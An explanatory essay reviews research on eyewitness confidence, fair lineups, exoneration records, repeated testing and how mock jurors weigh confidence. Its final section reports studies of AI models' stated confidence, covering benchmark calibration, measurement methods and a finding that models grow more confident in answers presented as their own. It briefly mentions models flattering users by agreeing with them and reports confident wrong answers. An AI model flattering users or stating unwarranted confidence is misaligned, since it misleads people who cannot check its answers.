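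An earlier field study in Hennepin County, Minnesota, is consistent with the Houston results. Klobuchar, Steblay and Caligiuri reported in 2006 on lineups in which the administrator did not know who the suspect was. When the suspect was a stranger, witnesses made 26 immediate and absolutely certain identifications, and 25 of them were of the suspect. Less certain witnesses picked the suspect about 60% of the time. The police had rules for choosing similar-looking fillers, but nobody tested whether the lineups were fair.

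### What exoneration records show

If confident witnesses are nearly always right on a first, fair test, wrongful convictions should seldom begin with a confident first identification. Brandon Garrett's study of the first 250 DNA exonerations in the United States is the usual evidence on this. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to 190 of those convictions, and he obtained trial records for 161 of them.

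Writers have described Garrett's results in different ways. *Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account. In 64 of the 161 cases, a witness had earlier picked a filler, another suspect or nobody. In 34, a witness testified to having been uncertain at first, and in 15, a witness said they had never seen the culprit's face. Some cases had more than one of these problems, so the total is 91 separate cases, or 57%.

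So the share of cases in which a witness admitted to having been unsure is 21%, not 57%. BBC Science Focus gives 92 cases instead of 91, possibly because someone worked backwards from the rounded percentage, and says that none of the witnesses in them had been confident at first. But that is close to true by definition, since Garrett counted these cases because the trial record revealed a problem with the witness. The important question is what happened in the other 70 cases, whose trial records reveal no such problem and contain no reliable measure of initial confidence.

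Berkowitz and colleagues object that some researchers have treated this silence as evidence. In 2018 Wixted and colleagues wrote that no witness in the 161 cases was both mistaken and highly confident at first. But only four of those cases had a full recording of the identification procedure. For the rest, Garrett had to rely on what witnesses said at trial, often years later, when their memories of their own confidence might have changed in either direction. Some who had hesitated may have remembered being sure, and others may have been sure from the start.

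A larger 2025 analysis by Wixted relies less on DNA cases. According to BBC Science Focus, which does not name the publication, his team examined more than 900 exonerations involving mistaken eyewitnesses and found reports of the first identification test in 208. In 18 of these, or 9%, the witness had confidently identified the innocent suspect. In the other 190, the witness had said the suspect was not there, picked a filler, or identified the suspect hesitantly.

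This is better evidence than the 91 cases, because it includes confident errors where the records show them. It shows how many mistaken witnesses had been confident, but a juror can't use it to work out how often confident witnesses are wrong. That would also require counting the confident witnesses who were right, and exoneration records leave them out.

The 208 cases are also not a random sample of mistakes. Most of the 900 had no report of the first test. A weak first identification can help overturn a conviction, and Wixted has counted five exonerations in which it did. An innocent defendant whom a witness confidently picked on the first test would not have had that help, so some confident errors may never have come to light.

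Still, the records make it unlikely that most mistaken witnesses were sure from the beginning. In many of these cases, the first test gave the police a reason for doubt. In *The cognitive science of eyewitness memory*, Mickes, Wilson and Wixted compare memory to other forensic evidence, which can be reliable when investigators collect it early and misleading once it is contaminated.

### When confident witnesses are wrong

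Berkowitz and colleagues do not deny that initial confidence is useful, and they agree that low confidence is a warning. They object to the idea that "confidence trumps all". Wixted had testified in a 2019 criminal trial in New York that a witness's confidence on the first test was the most important factor in judging reliability. In a 2025 article, Wixted and Mickes reject the slogan and say that courts should consider confidence alongside other evidence, such as how quickly the witness decided.

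One of the critics' examples is face-recognition ability. In research by Grabman and colleagues, people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident, and a court is unlikely to know how good a witness is at this. Children under 11 tend to be overconfident when they pick the wrong person, and confidence also seems to be less informative for adults over 40. Fast decisions are more often right than slow ones, so a confident witness who took several minutes deserves less trust than one who took a few seconds.

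The sharpest disagreement is about witnesses who had a poor view. Wixted and Mickes argue that most people know when their view was poor and demand a closer match before they say they are sure. In the experiment by Ayala and colleagues, participants saw the culprit from simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. Confident identifications became much rarer as the view got worse, but only a little less accurate. Highly confident participants picked a suspect more than 400 times at 10 feet and only 33 times at 210 feet, where 89% of their picks were correct.

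In a 2020 study, Lockamyeir and colleagues found a bigger drop in accuracy. About 97% of highly confident suspect picks were correct at a distance of 3 metres, compared with 63% at 20 metres, where participants could hardly tell the culprit from anyone else. Only 19 of 1,194 participants made such a pick at 20 metres, and Wixted and Mickes suggest that a few careless participants could have distorted the result. That is possible, but if confident errors from a long distance are rare in experiments, a very large study is needed to show that they are harmless. Knowing that most people in the witness's position would have been less sure also does little to help a juror who meets one of these rare witnesses.

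In 2021, Giacona and colleagues found signs of the same problem in the Houston data. Among highly confident witnesses with a good view, 87% of picks were of the suspect rather than a filler. With a poor view, the figure was 71%. Wixted and Mickes replied by pointing to two groups in the laboratory experiment with almost the same percentages, 88% and 73%. The experimenters knew who the culprit was, and in those groups 98% and 96% of the highly confident suspect picks were correct. So a poor view probably causes more confident mistakes, but in a fair lineup most of them are picks of fillers, which the police can recognise as mistakes.

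The 2025 virtual-reality experiment in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* is weaker evidence against Wixted and Wells than its main conclusion suggests. Its 1,055 participants saw a theft in which the culprits were visible for either 6 or 34 seconds, and high confidence did not predict accuracy at either duration. But 842 were children, and Wixted and Wells made their claim about adults. The adults made so few highly confident identifications that the researchers could not plot how accurate they were. Their reluctance fits the idea that people notice when their memory is weak, but it can't show whether the few confident identifications were accurate.

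Berkowitz and colleagues also point out that a witness's memory may change before the first official test. They imagine a shop clerk who is punched by a customer and later sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for a similar attack. The clerk decides that this is the same man, tells the police, and then confidently picks him from a perfectly run lineup. This counts as a first identification with high initial confidence, but the clerk may be recognising the man from the photograph rather than the attack. In a registry of 703 exonerations that involved mistaken eyewitnesses, 46% of the defendants had first become suspects because of something an eyewitness remembered, such as a description or a chance sighting in the street, so for them the lineup was partly a second test of the same memory.

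### Confidence when the procedure falls short

Few real lineups meet all five conditions, so it matters how quickly confidence becomes less useful when the police miss one. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) warn in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message* that just because confidence is informative under pristine conditions doesn't mean it is informative only then.

In the experiments with unfair lineups that Wixted and Wells reviewed, confident witnesses were still right more often than hesitant ones, but less often than they would have been with a fair lineup. A juror who ignored confidence would therefore lose information. However, when the innocent suspect's photo was an altered photo of the culprit, only about 70% of highly confident suspect picks were correct. At that rate, confidence still helps to rank witnesses, but it is far from proof of guilt.

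Other conditions seem to matter less. In one experiment that Mickes and colleagues describe, only some participants were warned that the culprit might be absent, but 93% of suspect picks were correct in both groups. The warning mostly makes people less willing to pick anyone, which protects innocent suspects by reducing identifications overall. The experiment did not record confidence, so it can't show directly whether the warning changes how well confidence predicts accuracy.

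Evidence on blind administration is mixed. Clark and colleagues found in 2013 that when an administrator steered witnesses towards the suspect, those who picked a guilty suspect were as confident as usual, while those who picked an innocent one were less confident, so confidence became a better guide to whether the suspect was guilty. Garrioch and Brimacombe had earlier found that an administrator's expectations made mistaken witnesses more confident. The timing of the influence may explain the difference. A witness pushed into a choice may feel unsure about it, while one who senses approval afterwards feels reassured. Blind administration prevents both kinds of influence.

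Mickes and colleagues add that experts have changed their minds about what a good lineup is. In 2011 many of them would have insisted on showing the photographs one at a time. But in the Houston study and in the experiment by Ayala and colleagues, witnesses were better at telling guilty from innocent suspects when they saw all the photographs together. A court that judged an identification only by the approved procedure of its day could therefore have given weight to the wrong details. The fifth condition, however, concerns the confidence statement rather than the lineup, and Mickes and colleagues agree with Wixted and Wells that confidence recorded at the first identification is likely to be more informative than confidence stated later.

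Some of the people in this dispute have since written a joint statement, *Eyewitness suspect identification*. In it, Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues agree that the old view was too simple in holding that confident identifications were only slightly more accurate than others. One of them, Ryan Fitzgerald, is among the critics who questioned whether the Houston lineups were fair.

### Testing a witness only once

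In 2021 Wixted and a group of psychologists and criminologists proposed that police should test a witness's memory of any one suspect only once, because the test itself changes the witness's memory. The Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done* describes this as a simple reform that would cost nothing. According to the association's *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once*, a lineup leaves a memory of every face in it, including the suspect's. An innocent suspect will therefore look more familiar the next time the witness sees him, and the witness will probably be more confident in identifying him.

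Police often test a witness more than once. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* describes a New York case in which detectives searched a database for black men within a certain height range who had been arrested in any of three precincts. A witness looked through the photographs and picked the 31st, which showed St. Clair Steward. The detectives then put Steward in a lineup, and the witness picked him again. He spent two months in jail before DNA evidence cleared him.

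The proposal matters most when a witness fails to pick the suspect on the first test and picks him later. This may have happened in many of the 64 cases in which Garrett found that a witness had first chosen someone else or nobody. Failing to pick the suspect on the first test is evidence that he is innocent. A witness who picks a filler in effect says that the filler looks more like the culprit than the suspect does, and witnesses pick fillers more often when the suspect is innocent. Courts may never hear about these first tests. In a 2013 survey, US police agencies said that they do not write a report of a lineup if the witness doesn't identify the suspect.

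In some experiments, confidence still predicted accuracy at a repeated lineup, so a second test does not always make confidence useless.

But a later confidence statement can predict accuracy just because the witness remembers the first one. Someone who was rightly sure on Monday will probably be sure again on Friday, so the police learn little from asking twice. To justify the risks of a second lineup, researchers would have to show that it helps separate right from wrong identifications when the police already have the witness's first choice and confidence.

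The rule has a drawback when the police run a poor first test. Sometimes they show a witness only the suspect, a procedure called a showup. Wixted and Mickes put high-confidence accuracy at about 80% for highly suggestive showups, compared with about 95% for pristine lineups. A fair lineup the next day can't fix this, because the witness may recognise the suspect from the showup. The first official test may have the same problem if the witness has already seen the suspect's face online.

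## How jurors use a witness's confidence

Recording a witness's confidence at a first, fair lineup protects an innocent defendant only if jurors give that record more weight than what the witness says in court. Psychologists test this with mock jurors, volunteers who read or watch testimony and decide whether to believe it. In some experiments, the researchers write the testimony so they can change only how sure the witness sounds. In others, the witnesses are volunteers who watched a filmed crime, and the researchers know which of them picked the right man.

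### How far confidence persuades

For decades, psychologists thought that jurors believed eyewitnesses far too easily. *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements* (Smalarz, 2015) describes a 1974 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus in which 18% of mock jurors voted to convict on circumstantial evidence alone, and 72% did when there was also an eyewitness. Even when the defence proved that the witness had very poor eyesight and had not been wearing his glasses, 68% voted to convict.

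Loftus compared having a witness with having none, so her result doesn't measure the effect of the witness's confidence. *Eyewitness confidence and mock juror decisions of guilt* (Slane and Dodson, 2022) combined 35 studies of that effect. Mock jurors were more inclined to believe a confident witness and to think the defendant guilty, but the differences were 0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations, which Slane and Dodson call modest. If judgements follow a bell curve, the average juror who heard a confident witness was more convinced than about 58% to 64% of the jurors who heard a less confident one.

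The researchers had expected a witness's confidence to persuade jurors more when expressed at trial than at the lineup, but they found no difference. It also didn't matter whether the witness expressed confidence as a number or in words. Jurors who knew the research on feedback would give the lineup statement much more weight than the one at trial.

For *Factoring the Role of Eyewitness Evidence in the Courtroom*, Garrett, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed videos of mock testimony to 1,684 people who matched the US population in age, race, gender and region. The videos varied in seven ways, including the type of crime, the race of the witness and defendant, and how confident the witness had been at the lineup and was in court. The researchers used a subset of the possible combinations that still let them separate the effects of each feature. Courtroom confidence influenced jurors most, whether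 the witness testified to low or high confidence at the lineup. A jury that reasoned this way could have heard about Jennifer Thompson's hesitation over the photographs and still have convicted Ronald Cotton.

The two findings differ on whether courtroom confidence is more persuasive than confidence expressed earlier. This may be because Garrett's jurors had two statements to compare, while a meta-analysis can include studies in which jurors heard only one. Jurors did not give the earlier statement the extra weight it deserves in either case.

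### Telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones

Trusting confident witnesses is reasonable if they are right more often, but it matters more to a court whether jurors believe accurate witnesses more often than mistaken ones. Smalarz and Wells (2014) measured this in *Post-identification feedback to eyewitnesses impairs evaluators' abilities to discriminate*. Witnesses watched a simulated crime and picked someone from a lineup, rightly or wrongly. The experimenter told some of them, "Good job! You got the guy," and told the rest nothing. All the witnesses then gave videotaped testimony to an interviewer who did not know who had been right or who had received praise. New volunteers, the evaluators, watched the tapes and decided whether each identification was accurate.

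In *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022) repeated the experiment with 128 witnesses and 128 evaluators. Each evaluator saw one witness of each of the four kinds. For both experiments, the table gives the share of witnesses that evaluators believed. The last column gives the share of judgements that would be right if half of the witnesses were accurate.

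| | Belief in accurate witnesses | Belief in mistaken witnesses | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, no praise | 70% | 36% | 67% |
| 2014, praise | about 63% | about 63% | 50% |
| 2022, no praise | 70% | 33% | 69% |
| 2022, praise | 68% | 57% | 55% |

Without praise, evaluators were right about two-thirds of the time. In the 2014 experiment, praise reduced their accuracy to chance. They believed mistaken witnesses 27 percentage points more often and accurate ones slightly less often. In the 2022 experiment, praise badly weakened their ability to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. The remaining gap of 11 points was not statistically significant, but evaluators still gave accurate witnesses somewhat higher marks on more detailed ratings of the testimony, such as how convincing it was (6.3 against 5.6 out of 10).

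Smalarz did not find this loss in the 2015 experiment, which used 162 evaluators and a very similar method. Overall, those evaluators believed 64% of accurate witnesses and 44% of mistaken ones, and praise did not significantly narrow the gap. Dozens of studies have shown that praise inflates witnesses' confidence. There is much less evidence that it also makes evaluators worse at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, and these three experiments come from closely connected researchers.

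In the 2022 experiment, praise raised the certainty that witnesses remembered having from 51% to 66% among mistaken witnesses and from 75% to 84% among accurate ones. The gap between the two groups shrank only from 25 points to 18, a change too small to be statistically reliable. Praised witnesses who were wrong still reported less certainty than unpraised witnesses who were right. Yet the gap in how much evaluators believed the two groups fell from 38 points to 11, so evaluators were probably responding to more than how certain the witnesses said they were. Smalarz points out that "pretty certain" can sound like a statement or a question, depending on the speaker's tone. Perhaps evaluators who saw only the numbers would have done better than those who watched the testimony, but the experiment did not test this.

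### Why cross-examination did not help

The legal scholar John Wigmore was thinking of liars when he called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but a mistaken eyewitness usually believes what she says. Lebensfeld and Smalarz showed cross-examination to half of their evaluators to test whether it could undo the harm caused by praising witnesses.

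The cross-examiner asked witnesses whether anyone had commented on their choice, and all 64 witnesses who had been praised said yes. When asked whether the praise might have affected how certain they said they were, 78% admitted it had or might have. The cross-examiner then described the research on feedback and asked whether the same thing could have happened to them, and 92% conceded it could have.

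These admissions made no measurable difference. Evaluators who saw the cross-examination believed 72% of the praised accurate witnesses and 61% of the praised mistaken ones, compared with 64% and 53% among evaluators who did not see it. Lebensfeld and Smalarz suggest that people do not realise how damaging praise can be. But nearly every praised witness makes this admission, so even a well-informed juror would learn little from it about who was mistaken, and at best would have a reason to trust all of them less.

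Cross-examining witnesses about the crime itself may work better than asking them about praise, because it tests their memory rather than their insight into how praise affected them. In a 1979 experiment by Wells and colleagues, a cross-examiner tried to catch witnesses in contradictions about the crime and sometimes slipped in a false detail, such as a jacket the culprit had not worn. Evaluators who watched this were better at telling accurate from mistaken witnesses than those who watched gentle, open-ended questioning. However, nobody had praised these witnesses, so we don't know whether hostile questions about the crime would also expose mistaken witnesses who had been told they were right.

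### When jurors distrust a confident witness

In some experiments, a witness's confidence made little difference to whether people believed an identification made after a poor view. Lebensfeld (2022), in *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated*, describes three studies with Smalarz in which people read short accounts of crimes. Readers trusted the identification less when the account mentioned poor viewing conditions, such as bad light, a long distance, a drunk witness or a culprit in disguise. The drop was larger for highly confident witnesses than for moderately confident ones, and under these conditions readers believed both at similar rates.

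This is hard to reconcile with the 1974 experiment, in which proof of the witness's bad eyesight barely changed the verdicts. The mock jurors in that experiment had other evidence and a whole case to decide, while Lebensfeld's readers judged a short account in which the poor view may have stood out.

It's also unclear whether the readers were right to discount confident identifications made after a poor view. Experts disagree about how much a poor view lowers the accuracy of such identifications at a fair lineup, and some think the drop is very small. If so, the readers were discounting good evidence. Lebensfeld and Smalarz tried to counter this with a jury instruction saying that highly confident witnesses are reliable even after a poor view, and in another study with an expert who said the same. Neither eliminated the effect, though the expert reduced it.

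Lebensfeld proposes that people see a confident witness who had a poor view as overconfident, and a less confident one as suitably cautious. In a further experiment, Lebensfeld told readers how well the witness's confidence and accuracy matched. Readers again distrusted confident witnesses who had had a poor view, but the results did not support the proposed explanation, perhaps because the information did not change readers' opinion of the witness as intended.

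Giving a reason can also make a confident witness less believable. In experiments by Dodson and Dobolyi, which Lebensfeld summarises, volunteers playing police officers saw a lineup along with the witness's statement. If a witness added "I remember his eyes", volunteers thought the witness was less sure, especially when the witness had claimed high confidence. Adding "He is very familiar" did not have this effect. Dodson and Dobolyi argue that the volunteers could look at the man's eyes and see nothing special about them, but could not check a feeling of familiarity. Cash and Lane later found that the drop in perceived confidence was much smaller when the feature really was distinctive. A witness can therefore be more believable when giving a vague reason than when giving one that jurors can check.

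### What a judge must know to discount confidence

People can judge a confident witness harshly when they learn he was wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, reports two experiments on this. In the first, people read testimony about a break-in from a witness who was either certain or openly unsure. They found the certain witness more credible, unless he turned out to be wrong about when he saw the culprit leave the room. After that mistake, they found the unsure witness more credible.

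In the second experiment, two witnesses to a car accident gave competing accounts. One was certain of everything, and the other was less sure about what she had been doing earlier that day. Readers at first found the certain witness more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their earlier activities, which had nothing to do with the accident, and that only the certain witness had been confident in her error. According to the British Psychological Society (BPS), readers now preferred the less confident witness, while Lebensfeld reports that they found the two about equally credible.

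MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney followed this up in 2008 to see whether people were simply reacting to errors. In one experiment, readers found a witness who had been unsure of the detail she got wrong more credible than one who had been certain of it. In another, a confident witness misidentified a passenger but regained her credibility because she had a good excuse: the passenger had an identical twin. The researchers conclude that people assume confidence is a good sign of accuracy until they get evidence about a particular speaker, and then judge whether that speaker was justified in being so sure.

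A judge can discount a confident speaker in this way only after learning that the speaker was wrong about something and how sure the speaker had been of it. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested what happens when that information is missing. In the main experiment, 377 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs of faces, with advice from a fictional advisor who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisors were about 95% confident in their estimates and others about 30%. Some were right about all five photographs, and others were wrong by at least 20 pounds every time.

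One group learned after each photograph whether the advisor had been right. They gave an average credibility rating of more than 4 to accurate advisors, 3.0 to inaccurate advisors who had been unsure, and 2.4 to inaccurate advisors who had been confident. Misplaced confidence therefore lowered an advisor's credibility, but it did not significantly change how far people moved their guesses towards the advice. That depended on whether the advisor was accurate.

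A second group never learned whether the advisor was right. They moved their guesses 93% of the way to a confident advisor's estimate and 60% of the way to an unsure advisor's. The accuracy of the advice made no difference, because they had no way of knowing it. Most people who judge AI answers to questions they cannot check are in a similar position, although this experiment used human advisors and simple numerical estimates.

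A third group could pay to learn whether the advisor was right about the next photograph. This cost one lottery ticket, and a perfect guess earned two. Over the five photographs, people with an unsure advisor paid 1.6 times on average, and people with a confident one only 0.6 times. Confidence made people less likely to check, so inaccurate advisors could avoid being checked by sounding sure. Confident advisors were about twice as persuasive as unsure ones among people who never paid, but no more persuasive among people who paid at least once. However, people chose whether to pay, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

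Jurors are mostly in the position of the second group. They need the witness because they cannot check for themselves whether the defendant was the culprit. A lawyer can look for mistakes in smaller details, but a witness who picked the wrong man may still remember the rest of the evening well. And an eyewitness usually makes only one identification, so jurors have no track record like the advisor's five photographs.

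A witness's earlier choice of a filler is the most useful exception, because everyone knows it was wrong. Palo Alto University's *Evaluations of testimony of eyewitnesses who participated in multiple identification procedures* summarises a 2020 study by Smalarz, Douglass and Chang of how evaluators respond to learning about a witness's previous lineups. As Lebensfeld describes the results, when a witness identified a suspect after picking a filler at an earlier lineup, evaluators believed the witness less if the earlier pick had been confident than if it had been hesitant. Jurors can use this information only if the police recorded the earlier lineup.

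In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) compared people who expressed too much confidence in words with people who expressed it through their manner. In an article quoted by Mendoza College of Business (2018), Meikle said that overconfident candidates who had shown their confidence nonverbally remained the most trusted choice even after people learned that the confidence was unjustified. This may be because an assured manner, unlike the words "I'm certain", makes no specific claim that can turn out to be wrong.

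### What courts tell jurors about confidence

Some US courts have responded to the research by discouraging jurors from using a witness's certainty at all, as Georgia's Supreme Court did in 2005. According to Garrett and colleagues, the highest courts of New Jersey, in 2011, and Massachusetts, in 2015, instead adopted reforms meant to help jurors focus on factors such as the witness's confidence at the lineup rather than in court.

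Wixted and Wells object to telling jurors to disregard confidence, arguing that this can help convict innocent people as well as acquit guilty ones. The instruction protects a defendant when the witness became certain only after the lineup, but jurors who follow it must also ignore any doubts the witness had at first. They must treat hesitant and confident identifications alike, although the Houston study estimated that the confident ones were about twice as likely to be right.

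The approach in New Jersey and Massachusetts avoids this objection, but there is little evidence that it changes what jurors do. In the experiment by Garrett and colleagues, judicial instructions had no detectable effect on how jurors assessed the witness. Their paper also cites several earlier studies in which reformed instructions failed to convey the research. The National Research Council, which reviewed the evidence for a 2015 report, also had doubts about instructions and preferred expert witnesses, but expert testimony made no difference in Garrett's experiment either.

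An instruction can also change verdicts without making them more accurate. Suppose a warning lowers jurors' belief in praised witnesses from 63% to 43%, whether the witnesses are accurate or mistaken. The jurors would convict fewer innocent people and fewer guilty ones. If half of the witnesses were accurate, the jurors would still judge only half of them correctly. To show that an instruction makes jurors better at judging witnesses, researchers have to test it with both accurate and mistaken witnesses.

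Smalarz tried showing evaluators a witness's early statement instead of describing it. In the 2015 experiment, half of the 240 witnesses answered questions on video about their certainty, view and attention before they could receive any praise. These early statements contained useful information, since experimenters who did not know which witnesses were right rated the accurate witnesses' answers higher. Some evaluators watched the early video after the witness's later testimony, with a note explaining why an immediate statement might be more reliable. They were no better at telling praised accurate witnesses from praised mistaken ones than evaluators who saw only the testimony. This was not a full test of the idea, because praise had done little harm to evaluators' judgement in that experiment and the video had little to correct. The order may also have mattered, since evaluators could have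 made up their minds before they saw the early statement.

Judges face a similar problem when a defence lawyer asks them to exclude an identification. As Smalarz explains, a judge first decides whether the police used a suggestive procedure and, if they did, whether the identification is reliable anyway. The second decision rests partly on the witness's own reports, and praising the witness inflates those reports. Misconduct that should count against the identification can therefore help it pass the reliability test. Smalarz notes that requests to exclude an identification rarely succeed.

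In *Judging Eyewitness Evidence*, Garrett (2020) argues that better jury instructions may be possible, but that even the best could confuse jurors, and that courts should prohibit witnesses from identifying the defendant in the courtroom. Witnesses would describe only what they saw at the crime and what they did at the lineup, so jurors would not have to discount a confident identification they had just watched. But the witnesses in the experiments by Smalarz and her colleagues made no courtroom identification. They answered questions on video about what they had seen and whom they had picked, and in two of the three experiments praise still made the mistaken witnesses much more convincing.

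## How an AI model's stated confidence changes after it answers or argues

Unlike an eyewitness, an AI model can answer hundreds of questions with known answers and state its confidence each time. In these tests, a model's initial confidence usually gives some indication of whether its answer is correct. But its confidence can rise after it answers or argues for a side, and can fall too far when someone disagrees.

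### How often confident answers are right

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. One question was whether a fund's rules had allowed convertible bonds on a certain date. In the harder version, the folder also held many irrelevant documents. Each model tried every question three times, ending each attempt with an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows how many answers were correct in the harder version, leaving out the few without a numerical confidence.

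| Model | Correct at 90–100% confidence | Correct at lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 71 of 76 (93%) | 20 of 47 (43%) |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 78 of 85 (92%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 72 of 81 (89%) | 23 of 37 (62%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 96 of 118 (81%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 82 of 103 (80%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 79 of 101 (78%) | 12 of 22 (55%) |

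Every model was right more often when it stated high confidence. Together, they were right 85% of the time at 90–100% confidence and 49% of the time below that. The 85% happens to match the figure for equally confident witnesses in Brewer and Wells's experiment, but both figures depend on how hard each test was.

GPT-5.6-sol was right more often overall than Qwen3.8-Max, but its confidence was much less useful for finding mistakes. It gave almost every answer at least 90% confidence, so a reader who checked only the answers below 90% would catch 4 of its 26 mistakes. The same rule would catch 27 of Qwen3.8-Max's 32. In the easier version of the test, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 answers at least 90% confidence, and 17% of them were wrong.

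The models' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than the table suggests, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong over their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". When the model had stated high confidence in such an answer, the error looks like overconfidence. By the original grades, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%, but after a provisional regrading the figure was about 50%.

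In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 slightly older models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some of the questions were impossible to work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers scored the answers using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better. An answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always said "25%" would score about 0.19.

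Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer's 0.105. Claude Opus 4.6 was, if anything, underconfident. But five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered 55% of the questions correctly but scored 0.367 because it often stated high confidence in wrong answers.

A model's record on easy questions is a poor guide to how far to trust it on hard ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, found that the models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models were given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They guessed the age at which the person would die and estimated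 the chance that the guess was right to within a set number of years. For a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34%, but the real chance was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 81%, and the real chance was 92%.

The models' confidence fell as the task got harder, but not far enough. Witnesses may do better, since those in the experiment by Ayala and colleagues seldom claimed high confidence after a poor view. Models that reasoned at length before answering also did better, with an average correlation of 0.94 between their stated confidence and their real chance of being right, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Still, overconfidence was greatest on hard questions, where people are most likely to need an AI model's help.

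### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

The simplest way to learn a model's confidence is to ask for a number, but the model generates that number in the same way as the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they express it. Some of the numbers seem to imitate human habits. In the study by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, the models without extended reasoning gave a multiple of five 91% of the time. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong.

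*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes research from 2026 that looked inside models to find where their stated confidence comes from. One group found that a model computes its confidence while it generates the answer and retrieves it when asked. Another found specific circuits that raise stated confidence on wrong answers. Stated confidence may therefore reflect real information about the answer, but in a distorted form.

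A second method, called P(True), shows the model a question with an answer and asks whether the answer is true. Researchers measure the probability that the model assigns to "true" as its next word. Companies often don't give outsiders access to these probabilities. The third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared the three methods on 99 trivia questions, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They had no access to internal probabilities, so for the second method they asked each model to state the probability that its earlier answer was true. For each method, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer would receive higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give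 50%.

The number stated with the answer scored 96% for DeepSeek Flash and 94% for Claude Sonnet 5. The later probability scored 92% and 96%. Agreement across three further attempts scored only 77% and 79%, partly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three further attempts agreed with four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight, so four matching answers from one model are weaker evidence than matching accounts from four independent witnesses. These scores are rough because the models made so few mistakes, but they suggest that a plain stated number can be a good measure on short factual questions.

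A model's stated confidence also depends on how the question is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning, confidence in the same answers moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 80%. A small change in confidence after an argument could therefore come from the wording of the question rather than the argument.

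### The same answer gets more confidence as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They used six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and four-option multiple-choice questions. They presented each option either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. They later repeated the test with GPT-5.2.

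The next table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own. It also shows the increase in calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are sorted into ten confidence bands.

| How researchers measured confidence | Six models: confidence | Six models: calibration error | GPT-5.2: confidence | GPT-5.2: calibration error |
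|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability assigned to "true" | +16 | +10 | +8 | +8 |
| Stated percentage | +18 | +18 | +11 | +9 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | +27 | +26 | +22 | +11 |

The effect on stated percentages was less than 2 points for the larger Llama model but 35 points for the larger Qwen model. It was smaller on other kinds of question, averaging 10 points on mathematics problems and 8 on questions about common misconceptions.

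Only one of the four options could be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them would add up to 100%. The average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure, when the user proposed the options, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own answers. Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers. The rise was most visible among some wrong answers that models gave almost no confidence when the user proposed them, but up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own. If wrong answers gain more than right ones, high confidence becomes weaker evidence of accuracy, as it does when an officer praises a witness.

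The experiment measures the effect of apparent authorship, since the researchers attributed all four options to the model, including ones it would never have chosen. The wording also differed slightly, with one version asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". In the experiment by Meyer and colleagues, rewording alone moved confidence by several points, so it may explain part of the average difference of 18 points here, but probably not most of it.

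Training to follow instructions contributes more to these models' overconfidence than this effect does. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared the models with earlier versions that had not yet had that training. When they measured calibration error from the probabilities the models gave to the four options, the training added 13 points and the chat format added only 3 more.

Models were less confident in users' answers than in their own, although their tendency to flatter users by agreeing with them should have had the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer it has produced as more likely to be right, on the assumption that it would otherwise have produced a different one. If so, it matters when someone asks for confidence. The best time to ask a witness is immediately after the choice, but by that point a model's answer may already have raised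 its confidence.

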